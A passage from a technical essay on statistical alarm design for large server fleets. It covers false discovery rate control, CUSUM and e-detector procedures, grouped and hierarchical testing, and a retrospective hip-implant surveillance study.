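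They also compared their rules with fixed thresholds on simulated data and found that both caught about as many anomalies at a given precision. In their view, the advantage of their rules is that users can choose a precision in advance, without examples of real anomalies. This advantage is doubtful for a fleet with rare faults, because users actually choose a limit on the decaying FDR, and ordinary precision can be much lower than that limit suggests. A fixed threshold based on a weekly false-alarm budget performs about as well and is easier to explain to the engineers who get paged.

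LORD also requires independent p-values. If the p-values can depend on each other in any way, LORD needs Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, which grows without limit as the number of checks increases. If each p-value depends only on the previous *L*, Rebjock and colleagues delay the effect of each alarm on later thresholds by *L* checks. This limits the ratio of the expected number of false alarms to η plus the expected number of all alarms, again with decaying memory. In a fleet whose metrics are related within each minute, *L* is at least 10,000.

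### Why waiting for the first alarm defeats the guarantee

A faulty software release may slow a service until someone fixes it. The company can keep a running total of evidence for each metric and, at every check, list the metrics whose totals are high enough. A metric leaves the list if its total falls too low. The FDR of this list depends on when the engineers read it.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that a finite average run length (ARL) conflicts with a limit on the FDR, and that conflict applies to this list. In a healthy fleet, a procedure with a finite ARL is certain to raise an alarm eventually, because any chance of staying silent forever would make the average wait infinite. If engineers read the list at that moment, every entry is false. The FDR is therefore one in the worst case across all the times at which metrics might change and all the rules for deciding when to read the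 list.

If the company's healthy fleet raises one false alarm a week, lasting one minute, the FDR at a time chosen in advance, such as 3 p.m. next Tuesday, is 1/10,080, or about 0.01%. The FDR at the time of the first alarm is 100%, because every alarm from a healthy fleet is false.

Conversely, for the FDR at the first alarm to be at most 10%, a healthy fleet must have at least a 90% chance of never raising an alarm, which makes the ARL infinite. Halme and Koivunen describe procedures that keep the worst-case FDR low at every fixed time by raising the CUSUM thresholds over time. They warn that these procedures can be slow to detect a late change because the threshold is already high by then.

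### Error over patience and e-detectors

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise in which the permitted FDR grows with the time spent monitoring. They define error over patience (EOP) as the largest possible value of

FDR when the engineers stop / expected number of checks before they stop

over all patterns of change and all stopping rules that use only the readings so far. If the EOP is at most α, engineers who monitor for *B* checks on average have an FDR of at most α*B*, even if they stop at the first alarm.

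Suppose the company wants an FDR of at most *q* = 0.1 over one week. It sets α to 0.1/10,080, or about 10⁻⁵ per check. In a healthy fleet, the first alarm then comes after an average of at least 1/α = 100,800 checks, or ten weeks. If the engineers are willing to wait ten weeks for an alarm, the limit on the FDR rises to 100%.

To meet such a limit, the company needs an e-detector for each metric, which is a non-negative running value that starts at zero. While the metric is healthy, its expected value is at most the expected number of checks, no matter when the engineers stop. The CUSUM value *M*, before taking logarithms, is an e-detector because it grows by at most one per check on average. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is another. At each check, it replaces *M* with (*M* + 1) × *L*, where *L* is the evidence from the latest reading. CUSUM keeps only the evidence for the most likely starting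 time of the fault, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting time.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas combine the e-detectors in a procedure they call e-d-BH. It sorts the *K* metrics by e-detector value from largest to smallest, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th value is at least *K*/(α*r*), and flags the top *r* metrics. For the company, *K*/α is 10,000 × 100,800, or about 10⁹. A metric therefore needs a value of about 10⁹ to be flagged alone, but a hundred metrics are all flagged if each reaches about 10⁷.

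| Metrics flagged together | Value each one needs | Approximate delay for a one-deviation shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁹ | 41 checks |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 37 checks |
| 100 | 10⁷ | 32 checks |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 28 checks |

CUSUM charts that send an engineer at most one false alarm a week need a value of 10⁸ for every metric. The new procedure is slower than these charts when fewer than ten metrics change and faster when more do. The differences are small because the evidence from a metric that shifts by one standard deviation typically grows tenfold in fewer than five checks.

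The proof starts with the size of the list. If it contains *N* metrics, each has a value of at least *K*/(α*N*), so 1/*N* is at most α/*K* times that metric's value. Each false entry adds 1/*N* to the false share, so the false share is at most α/*K* times the sum of the values of all the healthy metrics. There are at most *K* healthy metrics, and the expected value of each is at most the expected number of checks. The expected false share is therefore at most α times the expected number of checks. The proof doesn't require the metrics to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when the engineers can see every metric's readings.

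Real faults make false entries more likely because they lower the threshold for every other metric. With nine real changes in the fleet, the guaranteed average wait for the first false entry falls from ten weeks to one. If the engineers wait until five metrics are on the list and only two have changed, at least three entries are false, and the average wait is at least six weeks. With a single threshold for every metric, as on the company's CUSUM charts, the guaranteed wait for a false entry is the same however many real faults there are, so a single threshold is better for paging.

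The guarantee covers one list, read at a time the engineers choose. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow each metric to change only once, and they leave open how errors add up over repeated repairs and new faults. After an incident, the company could reset every value to zero and start a new period with a new budget, but it would lose the evidence about any fault still developing.

### Evidence that does not depend on the tail

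The evidence *L* is usually only as reliable as the distributions assumed for the readings, but e-detectors also work with cruder evidence. In one experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas multiplied the running value by 1.5 when a reading was above its normal level and by 0.5 when it was below. This factor averages one if a healthy reading is equally likely to fall on either side, regardless of earlier readings. An extreme reading counts no more than a slightly high one, so a heavy tail can't cause a false alarm.

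This method takes longer to detect a real change. Because each check can multiply the CUSUM value by at most 1.5, the value needs at least 52 checks to reach 10⁹, even if the service has stopped responding. A shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed readings takes about 90 checks to detect instead of 41. The company would still have to remove daily rhythms from the readings first.

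In the experiment, 20 of 100 streams shifted, and the noise followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. The FDR stayed well below its 5% limit, whether the streams were independent or had a correlation of 0.5. The procedure also identified changed streams sooner than the version that used one threshold for all streams.

### The price of a stronger guarantee

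*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) covers fleets whose membership changes, such as a cloud service that starts extra servers at noon and shuts them down at night. For a metric present from the beginning, the method divides the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by the number of checks so far. The result averages at most one on a healthy metric, so it is an e-value. The method then applies a Benjamini-Hochberg rule to the e-values. This limits the FDR at any time fixed in advance, but not at the time of the first alarm.

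Dandapanthula and Ramdas replace the e-detector with an e-process to get a limit that holds whenever the engineers stop. The expected value of an e-process is at most one at any stopping time. They ensure this by giving less weight to evidence for faults that start later. A fault that starts at check *j* can have a weight of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), since these weights add up to one. With *q* = 0.1, a healthy fleet then has at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm.

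The next table compares approximate delays in detecting a one-deviation shift in a single metric out of 10,000, with *q* = 0.1. For e-d-BH, the company sets the threshold for a year of monitoring, which raises it from 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁰.

| Rule | When the 10% limit holds | Fault after 1 hour | Fault after 1 week | Fault after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | At any time fixed in advance | 32 checks | 41 checks | 49 checks |
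| E-d-BH, set for one year | At any stopping time, if monitoring lasts up to a year on average | 49 checks | 49 checks | 49 checks |
| E-processes | At any stopping time | 39 checks | 60 checks | 76 checks |

The delay of the e-processes grows without limit, as Halme and Koivunen's warning suggests, but so slowly that the strongest guarantee adds only 27 minutes after a year. It adds about two minutes for a fault of four standard deviations if the total is designed for faults of that size. Alpha-death is much more damaging for spikes, because a single reading has to cross the strict threshold, whereas the evidence from a persistent fault keeps multiplying until it crosses.

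### Comparisons on simulated streams

Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau published an earlier method in 2013. At each check, it calculates a p-value for each stream, which is the probability that a healthy stream would have a CUSUM total at least as high as the current one. It then uses the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select the streams to flag. If the streams are independent, the method limits the FDR at any time fixed in advance.

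Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared it with their own procedures and two Bayesian ones on 100 independent streams, watched for up to 400 checks with an FDR limit of 5%. Nothing changed in one setting, while in another, half the streams shifted by half a standard deviation at check 251. Monitoring stopped at the first alarm. The table gives averages over 3,000 runs, but the delay averages include only runs that had no alarm before the change.

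| Procedure | FDR, no change | FDR, 50 streams change | Changed streams in the first report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-d-BH | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0 | 29 checks |
| One threshold for all streams | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 30 checks |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each check | 91% | 82% | 0.6 | 12 checks |
| Gandy and Lau, 5%/400 at each check | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 39 checks |
| Bayesian, Chen and colleagues | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 33 checks |
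| Bayesian, Lu and colleagues | 95% | 92% | 0.1 | 14 checks |

In healthy runs, Gandy and Lau's method kept the FDR close to 5% at checks 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But a 5% chance of a false list at each check becomes a 91% chance of at least one within 400 checks, and the engineers in this experiment acted on the first list. Dividing the level by 400 solves this, because the FDR at the first alarm can't exceed the sum of the FDRs at all 400 checks. The simulation suggests that this correction is stricter than necessary, since it delayed detection by about ten checks compared with e-d-BH.

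The Bayesian procedures combine the readings with an assumption about how often and when streams change to calculate the probability that each stream is still normal. Lu and colleagues flag as many streams as possible while keeping the average of these probabilities among the flagged streams at or below 5%. Chen and colleagues require much stronger evidence when few streams look suspicious. If they flag only one stream out of 100, its probability of being normal must be at most 0.05%. Both procedures limit the FDR of the first report only on average over the assumed pattern of changes.

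In the simulations, both procedures assumed that half the streams would eventually change, typically within the first few hundred checks. When the data followed this pattern, Lu and colleagues' procedure had an FDR of 3.8% and reported after 26 checks, while e-d-BH took 53. But Lu and colleagues' procedure raised a false alarm in 95% of runs when no stream changed. A company with years of incident records could choose a more realistic assumption and benefit from the faster detection. The procedure would be less safe for a new fleet with an unknown fault rate.

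The first report usually listed only one or two of the 50 changed streams, so Dandapanthula and Ramdas also measured how long each procedure took to flag 80% of them at once. With the change at check 101, e-d-BH took 77 checks, the single threshold took 112, and Lee and colleagues' rule took 68. Lee and colleagues' rule raised a false alarm in 5.9% of healthy runs, only slightly above 5%, although its guarantee doesn't cover stopping at the first alarm. Separate charts with no correction for the number of streams also took 68 checks but raised a false alarm in 97% of healthy runs.

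### A trial on hip implants

In *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) combined CUSUM charts with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They used British medical records from 2004 to 2012, which covered about 252,000 hip operations with 236 types of cup, the part of the implant that forms the socket. An implant that fails needs a second operation, called a revision. Every quarter, the researchers calculated a CUSUM score for each type of cup, designed to detect a revision rate 1.5 times that of popular implants in similar patients. They obtained p-values by simulating 800,000 scores for each type and ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a level of 1/160.

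They chose this level to make the ARL about 160 quarters, or 40 years. That would be correct if the quarters were independent, but CUSUM scores carry over from one quarter to the next. Without independence, the chance of a false alarm within *n* quarters is still at most *n*/160 if no implant is faulty and the procedure is valid in each quarter. This bound guarantees an average wait of only about 80 quarters before a false alarm. The same sum that corrects Gandy and Lau's method limits the FDR at the first alarm in the 32 quarters of monitoring to at most 32/160, or 20%.

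The method raised alarms repeatedly for three cups over a year or more. One was the DePuy ASR resurfacing cup, whose first alarm came in the last quarter of 2009, before the national registry first reported it as an outlier in April 2010. The method also raised an alarm for the Biomet M2A-38 cup in 2012, two years before the registry did. The method missed the Ultima cup, which only 192 patients had received. These comparisons are retrospective, so they don't show how early anyone would have acted on the alarms.

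Nine other cups raised at least one alarm, and six of them raised only one. Three of those six had fewer than 60 patients each. With an ARL of 160 quarters, a healthy set of implants should produce about 0.2 false alarms in 32 quarters. Either several of these cups performed badly for a time, or the p-values were less accurate than the calculation assumes. Begun and colleagues suggest taking alarms seriously when a widely used implant has raised at least two or three. They also acknowledge that their method for adding FDR control to the CUSUM charts is a heuristic that still needs testing by simulation.

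The method did less well on the 1,178 combinations of a cup and a head, the ball that fits into it. In the model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the DePuy ASR cup triggered its first alarm in the first quarter of 2010. The combination of that cup and its matching head didn't trigger one until the third quarter, after the registry's report. Begun and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to making more comparisons with fewer patients in each.

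## Combine metrics into groups and test at several levels

In the hip implant trial, pooling all the patients with the DePuy ASR cup gave an earlier alarm than separating them by type of head. Pooling helps when one fault affects many related measurements, but each too weakly to stand out on its own. Suppose the company's 10,000 metrics belong to 100 services, with 100 metrics each. If a software release makes every part of one service slightly slower, the average of that service's metrics can reveal it long before any single metric does.

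### What an average gains and loses

The company first expresses each reading as a number of standard deviations from the metric's normal level, with the sign chosen so that higher is worse. The average of *K* independent metrics then has a standard deviation of 1/√*K*. If *s* of the metrics shift by δ, the average shifts by *s*δ/*K*. Dividing this shift by the standard deviation of the average gives the signal:

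signal = (*s*δ/*K*) / (1/√*K*) = *s*δ/√*K*

Suppose all 100 metrics of one service shift by one standard deviation and the other 9,900 stay normal. The next table compares three ways to look for this fault, each limited to one false page a week.

| What the company checks | Number of series | Threshold | Signal | Chance of an alarm at one check | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual metrics | 10,000 | 5.73 | 1 on each of 100 metrics | 0.01% | 6 days |
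| Service averages | 100 | 4.89 | 10 on one service | over 99.99% | 1 check |
| Fleet average | 1 | 3.89 | 1 | 0.2% | 9 hours |

CUSUM charts on the individual metrics would do much better than fixed thresholds, but the first alarm from the 100 charts would still take about 17 checks.

The fleet average performs poorly because it includes 9,900 healthy metrics, which add noise but no signal. An average of *K* metrics gives a stronger signal than a single faulty metric only if more than √*K* of them shift, which is more than 10 metrics in a service of 100, or more than 100 in the whole fleet.

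Averaging a service's metrics can hide a fault that affects only one of them. If only the response time shifts, the signal in the service average is a tenth of the signal in the response time. The response time would have to rise from 200 to about 1,180 milliseconds for the service average to have an even chance of raising an alarm, compared with 315 milliseconds if the company checks it separately. A single metric can hide problems in the same way if it is itself an average. Google gives the example of a service with an average response time of 100 milliseconds in which 1% of requests take five seconds. It recommends counting the requests in each range of response times, such as 30 to 100 and 100 to 300 milliseconds, so that the slow ones stay visible.

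Changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. If a faulty load balancer raises the load on 50 servers by one standard deviation and lowers it on 50 others by the same amount, the average load doesn't change. Failures can also hide slowness, because requests that fail quickly may bring down the average response time. Google therefore advises measuring the response times of failed and successful requests separately.

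The company can keep upward and downward shifts from cancelling by squaring the standardised readings before adding them up. For 100 healthy independent metrics, the sum of squares averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. A shift of one standard deviation in every metric, up or down, raises that average by 100. If the company allows one false page a week across 100 services, a single check catches this change about three-quarters of the time. The plain average would catch it almost every time if all the metrics moved in the same direction, but couldn't reliably detect it if half rose and half fell.

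### Common noise limits the gain

The signal of 10 requires independent fluctuations. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of ρ, part of the noise is common to all of them and doesn't average out. The signal becomes

signal = *s*δ / √(*K*(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between metrics in the service | Signal when all 100 shift by one deviation | Chance of an alarm at one check |
|---|---|---|
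| 0 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.02% |

Adding more metrics to the group hardly helps once shared noise dominates. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the group from 100 to 200 metrics raises the signal only from 3.0 to 3.1, and it can't exceed 3.2 however many metrics are added.

The table assumes that the company knows the true spread of each service average. If it calculates the spread as 1/√*K* and overlooks a correlation of 0.01, its threshold of 4.89 standard deviations is really 3.5, and the 100 services raise about 530 false pages a week. The company can avoid this by measuring the spread of each average directly from past normal weeks.

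Some noise that services share is easy to remove. If an increase in visitors at noon raises every metric in the fleet, the company can subtract the fleet average from each service's average. This reduces the shift caused by a fault in one service by only 1%, because that service makes up 1% of the fleet. As with the empirical null, the company also has to monitor the fleet average to catch a fault that affects every service.

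Halme and Koivunen mention a more general remedy called whitening, which transforms correlated normal readings into independent ones. It requires an accurate estimate of the correlations before any fault occurs. Whitening can't restore the signal of 10 when all 100 metrics share the noise equally, because a shift in every metric then looks exactly like the noise. It does help find a single faulty metric, because comparing that metric with the rest of its service removes shared noise. At a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance and makes the shift about 1.4 times as large when measured in standard deviations.

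### Between the maximum and the average

Checking every metric separately amounts to checking the largest reading. This works best when one metric changes, while checking the average works best when all of them change by the same amount. The company rarely knows in advance how many metrics a fault will affect, so statisticians have looked for rules that work reasonably well in both cases.

*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposed adding up the CUSUM totals of all streams and raising an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Because a CUSUM total can't fall below zero, healthy streams can't cancel the evidence from faulty ones. As the permitted average run length (ARL) grows, the detection delay approaches the shortest possible for every combination of affected streams. The method also works when a fault reaches different streams at different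 times.

Its weakness is the noise from healthy streams. With 100 streams and totals designed for a one-deviation shift, the healthy totals add up to about 54 on average. The alarm threshold for an ARL of 5,000 checks is 88.5, so a single faulty stream has to add roughly 35 almost by itself. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* also notes that the detection delay is relatively long when few streams change.

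Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce this noise by giving little weight to weak evidence. They assume that a change affects each stream with some probability *p*₀. For each possible starting time of the change, let *U* be the sum of a stream's standardised readings since then, divided by the square root of their number and set to zero if negative. The method adds up

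log(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*U*²/2))

over all the streams and takes the largest sum over the possible starting times. With *p*₀ = 0.1, the formula changes each stream's contribution as follows.

| *U* | Contribution if every stream is assumed to change, *U*²/2 | Contribution with *p*₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.2 |

The formula removes nearly all of the contribution from a stream at *U* = 1, which a healthy stream often reaches by chance, but keeps most of the contribution from a stream at *U* = 5. *U* adapts to the size of the shift, so the company doesn't have to guess that size as it would for an ordinary CUSUM chart. But the system has to store recent readings and repeat the calculation for many starting times, so Xie and Siegmund consider only the last 200.

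The simulation used 100 independent streams, with every method's threshold set for an ARL of about 5,000 checks. The streams that changed all shifted up by one standard deviation.

| Streams that change | Delay with the maximum | Delay with Mei's sum | Delay with the mixture, *p*₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 checks | 53.2 checks | 31.6 checks |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
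| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mixture is the fastest of the three in every row except the first, where it takes six checks longer than the maximum. It was tuned for about 10 changed streams but was also fast when 3 or 100 changed. Xie and Siegmund found that setting *p*₀ somewhat too high usually does less harm than setting it too low.

An ARL of 5,000 checks is about three and a half days, so 100 services with these thresholds would raise about 200 false alarms a week. To meet its budget, the company needs an ARL of about a million checks for each service. In the simulations, doubling the ARL raised the mixture's threshold by about 0.9, so a 200-fold increase would raise it by roughly seven. The higher threshold would delay detection by about 14 more checks if one stream changes, but by much less than one check if all 100 change.

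The company can also run two mixtures at once, each allowed half the false-alarm rate. In a simulation with 400 streams, Xie and Siegmund compared a single mixture at *p*₀ = 0.1 with a pair at 0.02 and 0.33. The pair cut the detection delay from 23 checks to 18 when one stream shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, and from 14 to 12 when 160 streams shifted by 0.2.

In these simulations, a fault that affects more streams also produces more total evidence, which partly explains the shorter delays. Halme and Koivunen separated the two effects when they compared six methods on 100 streams, with an ARL of about 1,000. They let 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams change but kept the total evidence per check constant, so when all 100 changed, the typical shift in each was only 0.1 standard deviations. When few streams changed, the three fastest methods were Xie and Siegmund's mixture, Chan's method, and the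 method by Chen and colleagues, all of which suppress weak evidence from individual streams. Their advantage shrank as the change spread to more streams.

A method based on the James-Stein estimator did increasingly well as more streams changed. It estimates every stream's shift from recent readings, pulls all the estimates towards zero, and uses the results in a CUSUM chart. The pull towards zero reduces the total estimation error when many shifts are small. A plain average would have done poorly even with all 100 streams affected, because nearly a third of the simulated shifts were negative and would have cancelled some of the positive ones. By the formula for the signal, it would have had about 45% of the signal that 100 equal shifts would give.

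Not knowing the sizes of the shifts has a cost of its own. For *K* streams with arbitrary unknown shifts, Halme and Koivunen cite a lower limit on the worst-case evidence that any method needs before it can raise an alarm:

log(ARL) + (*K*/2) log log(ARL)

plus a term that stays bounded as the ARL grows. For a service with 100 metrics and an ARL of a million checks, the first part is about 14 and the second about 131. The limit is only a rough guide at this size, but it gives a good reason to use a simple average when past incidents show that a service's metrics usually move together. The average assumes the pattern of the change and doesn't have to learn 100 separate shifts.

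### Counting small p-values with higher criticism

Higher criticism is a way to test whether a group contains more small p-values than chance would produce. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. They considered a large set of normal readings in which either all are healthy or a small share have shifted upwards by the same amount. For a cut-off *t*, about *Kt* of *K* healthy metrics should have p-values of *t* or less. The score is the difference between the actual and expected numbers, divided by the standard deviation:

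(number of p-values ≤ *t* − *Kt*) / √(*Kt*(1 − *t*))

The test uses the largest score over a range of cut-offs, so nobody has to guess how many metrics have changed. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 metrics shift by three standard deviations. The average of all 100 then shifts by only three of its own standard deviations. At a cut-off of 0.01, however, about eight metrics have p-values below the cut-off, compared with one expected by chance, and the score is about 7.

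The score is a poor basis for pages because similar scores can have very different probabilities. The table shows three patterns in a healthy service of 100 independent metrics.

| Pattern | Score | Chance of at least this many small p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p-value of 0.0001 or less | 9.9 | 1% |
| 3 p-values of 0.001 or less | 9.2 | 0.015% |
| 10 p-values of 0.01 or less | 9.0 | 0.000008% |

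If the company accepts one false page a week across 100 services, each check can have a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻⁶. A healthy service produces a single p-value of 10⁻⁸ with about that probability, and the resulting score is 1,000, so the threshold has to be near 1,000. The third pattern would never reach that threshold, even though its probability is less than a tenth of the allowed 10⁻⁶. The company can instead calculate the probability of each count directly, as in the last column. If it uses three cut-offs, it can allow each a third of the 10⁻⁶.

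These probabilities also depend on accurate p-values. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) mentions tests by Arias-Castro and Wang that require only that healthy readings have a symmetric distribution. Correlation between metrics is a more serious problem for a fleet, because one burst of shared noise can produce ten small p-values.

### Test services first, then the metrics inside them

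A group alarm identifies the service but not the faulty metrics, which engineers need to know to make a repair. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that methods that combine streams can raise an alarm sooner partly because they don't have to select which streams to report.

*Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) warns that a low false discovery rate (FDR) for individual findings doesn't guarantee a low one for groups. Suppose the company runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on all 10,000 metrics at a level of 10%, then looks up which services the flagged metrics belong to. If three services each have 20 metrics that shift by four standard deviations, the procedure finds about 41 of the 60 faulty metrics and raises about five false alarms. The true alarms all fall in those three services, but the false ones are scattered over four or five others, so about 60% of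 the services on the list are healthy.

Testing in two stages avoids this. The company first selects services, then tests only the metrics in them. The second test has to be stricter because the company chose those services for their unusual readings. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) illustrates the danger of skipping this adjustment with 100 groups of two healthy metrics each. Selecting every group with a p-value below 0.05 leaves about ten groups. Running a Bonferroni test at 5% inside each of these then produces a false alarm in about half of them.

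Their correction multiplies the level of the second test by the share of groups selected. If the company selects *R* of *m* services and wants a limit of *q*, it tests the metrics inside each selected service at level *Rq*/*m*. With 3 of 100 services selected and a limit of 10%, the level is 3 × 0.1/100, or 0.3%.

The proof for independent services resembles Wang's proof for the ordinary procedure. If service *i* is one of *k* selected services, the company tests its metrics at level *kq*/*m*, which limits the expected false share within that service to *kq*/*m*. The service counts for 1/*k* of the average over selected services, so it contributes at most *q*/*m*. All *m* services together contribute at most *q*.

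The two-stage method gives different guarantees at each level:

| Level | What the method limits |
|---|---|
| Services | With Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, the expected share of selected services that have no fault |
| Metrics | The false share inside each selected service, averaged over those services, at an expected 10% |
| All flagged metrics together | Nothing |

The last row matters if engineers merge the results into one list. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected groups. In 36 of them, the only finding is correct, and each of the other four has ten findings, five of them false. The false share averages 5% across the groups, but 20 of the 76 findings on the merged list are false, or 26%.

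Like the ordinary FDR, this average can't guarantee that only a small proportion of the alarms in a particular service are false, because every alarm in a healthy service is false.

In the example with three faulty services, the second test finds about 41 of the 60 metrics, as many as the single test on the whole fleet, and raises almost no false alarms in those services. However, the two-stage method is less likely to flag a single moderately unusual metric in a fourth service. With Simes's test for each service, described below, that metric would need a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁵ or less. The limit in the single test is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the faults in other services loosen it.

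Benjamini and Bogomolov prove that the guarantee for metrics also holds without independent services, under the positive dependence that the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure permits, if the company uses that procedure or Bonferroni inside each service and selects services with a suitable rule, such as Benjamini-Hochberg. Selecting services with Storey's adaptive version requires an extra correction because changing one selected service's p-value can change how many others the company selects.

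Bogomolov and colleagues extended the method to any number of levels. At each level, the company multiplies *q* by the shares selected along the path from the top. If it selects one of five data centres and then 3 of the 20 services inside it, it tests the metrics in those services at 0.1 × 1/5 × 3/20, again 0.3%. The corresponding error rate weights a false alarm more heavily in a branch with few findings than in one with many.

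Yekutieli (2008) had already developed a method for testing a tree from the top down in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*. Bogomolov and colleagues object that it relies on very strong independence assumptions. A service's p-value can't be independent of its metrics' p-values if the company calculates them all from the same readings.

*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) addresses a related problem that arises when users keep only the most specific findings. Suppose a list has nine true entries and one false one, and six of the true entries are services or data centres whose faulty metrics are also on the list. If engineers delete those six as redundant, the false share rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4. A limit on the probability of any false alarm would still hold, because deleting entries can't add a false one.

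### What a test at the top misses

If the first test does not flag a service, the company never examines that service's metrics, however extreme one of them may be. The choice of the first test therefore determines which faults the method can find.

Bogomolov and colleagues emphasise Simes's test, which calculates a service's p-value from the p-values of its *K* metrics. The company sorts the metrics' p-values, multiplies the *j*-th smallest by *K*/*j*, and takes the lowest result. The service's p-value is at most *q* exactly when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level *q* would flag at least one of its metrics. If the company selects services by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to their Simes p-values, the second stage therefore always flags at least one metric in each selected service.

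The next table compares Simes's test with the service average when only one of 100 services has a fault and *q* is 10%.

| Test for each service | Chance of selecting it when all 100 metrics shift by one deviation | Chance when one metric shifts by six deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Simes | 3% | 94% |
| Both, each with half the permitted error | over 99.9% | 92% |

Using both tests has very little downside and covers both kinds of fault. To combine them, the company doubles the smaller of the two p-values and uses the result as the service's p-value.

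The test on a service's average can select the service even when the second stage finds no individual metric to report. When all 100 metrics shift by one standard deviation, the chance that any of them passes the stricter second-stage test in the same minute is only a few per cent. Benjamini and Bogomolov accept this outcome because weak evidence spread over a group can be enough to show that something has changed without showing where. The company can report the service alone and wait for more readings. If successive readings are independent, each metric's shift equals 3.2 standard deviations of its ten-minute average. At the 0.3% level, the second stage would then name about half of the 100 metrics.

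### Paging on symptoms that users feel

Google's advice to page mainly on symptoms puts top-level testing into practice. A symptom is a problem that users notice, such as slow or failed requests, and its cause may be an overloaded processor or a damaged cable. Hundreds of possible causes produce the same few symptoms, so alarms on those symptoms cover them all. These alarms also weight each cause by its effect on users. If one of 100 servers fails and the others take over its work, the users' error rate stays low and nobody gets a page.

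Google recommends monitoring at least four metrics for a user-facing service: response time, traffic, errors and saturation, which is how full the service's most limited resource is. Monitoring these four for each of the company's 100 services gives 400 metrics. If those 400 get the whole weekly budget for false pages, their threshold is 5.16 standard deviations instead of 5.73, which helps only a little.

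Google also distinguishes between tests from outside a system, which imitate a user, and measurements from inside it. Outside tests are useful for paging because they react only to problems that are already happening, so they are almost useless for imminent problems, such as a disk that will be full in four hours. They can also miss failures that the software hides by retrying requests. If every request succeeds on the second attempt, users notice little until the retries overload the system.

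Google therefore makes an exception for causes that are very definite and very imminent, and lists nearly exhausted resources as a reason to page someone. Some symptoms need their own test. One of Google's examples is a software release that makes private content readable by anyone. Requests would still succeed at normal speed, so the usual four measurements could look healthy.

Slow reads are a symptom to the engineers who run a database, but a cause to those who run a website that depends on it. Alarms can be arranged in a tree that follows such dependencies between services, though Google reports only limited success with complex versions. Its teams change their systems so often that few maintain such rules, except for very stable parts. For the same reason, a company that tests at several levels should prefer a few groups that rarely change, such as services and data centres, over a detailed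 map of dependencies.

### How to choose the levels

The right groups depend on the faults that actually occur, so the company should start from its incident records.

1. **List past faults.** For each one, record which metrics moved, in which direction and by how many standard deviations.

2. **Find the grouping in which they moved together.** Suppose each service has one metric on each of 100 racks of machines. A power fault that shifts all 100 metrics on one rack by one deviation gives a signal of 10 in the rack average but only 0.1 in each service average. If both kinds of fault occur, the company can monitor both kinds of average.

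3. **Make sure the groups match what the engineers will act on.** Benjamini and Bogomolov discuss a study of 740 people that tested 448,293 genetic variants against 31,622 locations in the brain. The researchers first grouped the tests by location, although their aim was to find variants that affect the brain. Benjamini and Bogomolov recommended grouping them by variant instead.

4. **Split groups that mix unrelated problems.** The team behind Google's App Engine, a service for running web applications, originally had one error rate for all failed requests. Google reports that separating errors by type let the team set different thresholds for customers' mistakes and server failures, which made the alarms more accurate. This works only when a label has few possible values. Another team wanted to separate its data by customer records, but there were millions of them, so it searched the logs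 after an alarm instead.

5. **Choose a statistic for each group.** An average is enough if nearly all the metrics usually move in the same direction. If the number varies, the company can use Xie and Siegmund's mixture, or an average together with checks on individual metrics.

6. **Divide the false-alarm budget between the levels.** For one false page a week in total, the company might use the following shares.

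| Level | Series | Share of the budget | Threshold | Shift with an even chance of detection at one check, if metrics are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average | 1 | 10% | 4.42 | 0.04 deviations in all 10,000 metrics |
| Service averages | 100 | 40% | 5.07 | 0.5 deviations in all 100 metrics of a service |
| Individual metrics | 10,000 | 50% | 5.85 | 5.85 deviations in one metric |

Testing at the two upper levels raises the threshold for individual metrics only from 5.73 to 5.85. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.01, the shift in the first row rises tenfold to 0.44 deviations, and the shift in the second row rises to 0.7.

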